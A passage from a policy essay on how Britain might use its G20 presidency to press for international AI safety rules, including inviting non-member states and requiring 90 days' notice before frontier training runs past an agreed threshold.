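The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Of the UN's 193 members, 97 have no seat, either directly or through those unions. They include Bangladesh, Pakistan, Vietnam and the Marshall Islands. A host can invite guests, and Britain could use those invitations for countries exposed to AI accidents but with little leverage of their own.

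Agreement will be difficult. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations don't bind anyone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The United States has already voted against a UN panel that only writes reports. Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes, so it would have little domestic regulation to offer as an example. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in September. But Britain would be a founder under MacAskill's plan, so outsiders might reasonably doubt its neutrality.

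Under a modest addition, any state or joint project planning a run past an agreed threshold would have to give every UN member the same 90 days' notice, safety summary and written answers that the earlier clauses and timetable require of a consortium. This would be easier to agree on than a veto, and could later go into a consortium's charter. The main advantage of asking now is that in 2027 the leading states would still need other countries' chips, researchers and customers, and a government that refused even to notify the rest of the world would have to explain why.
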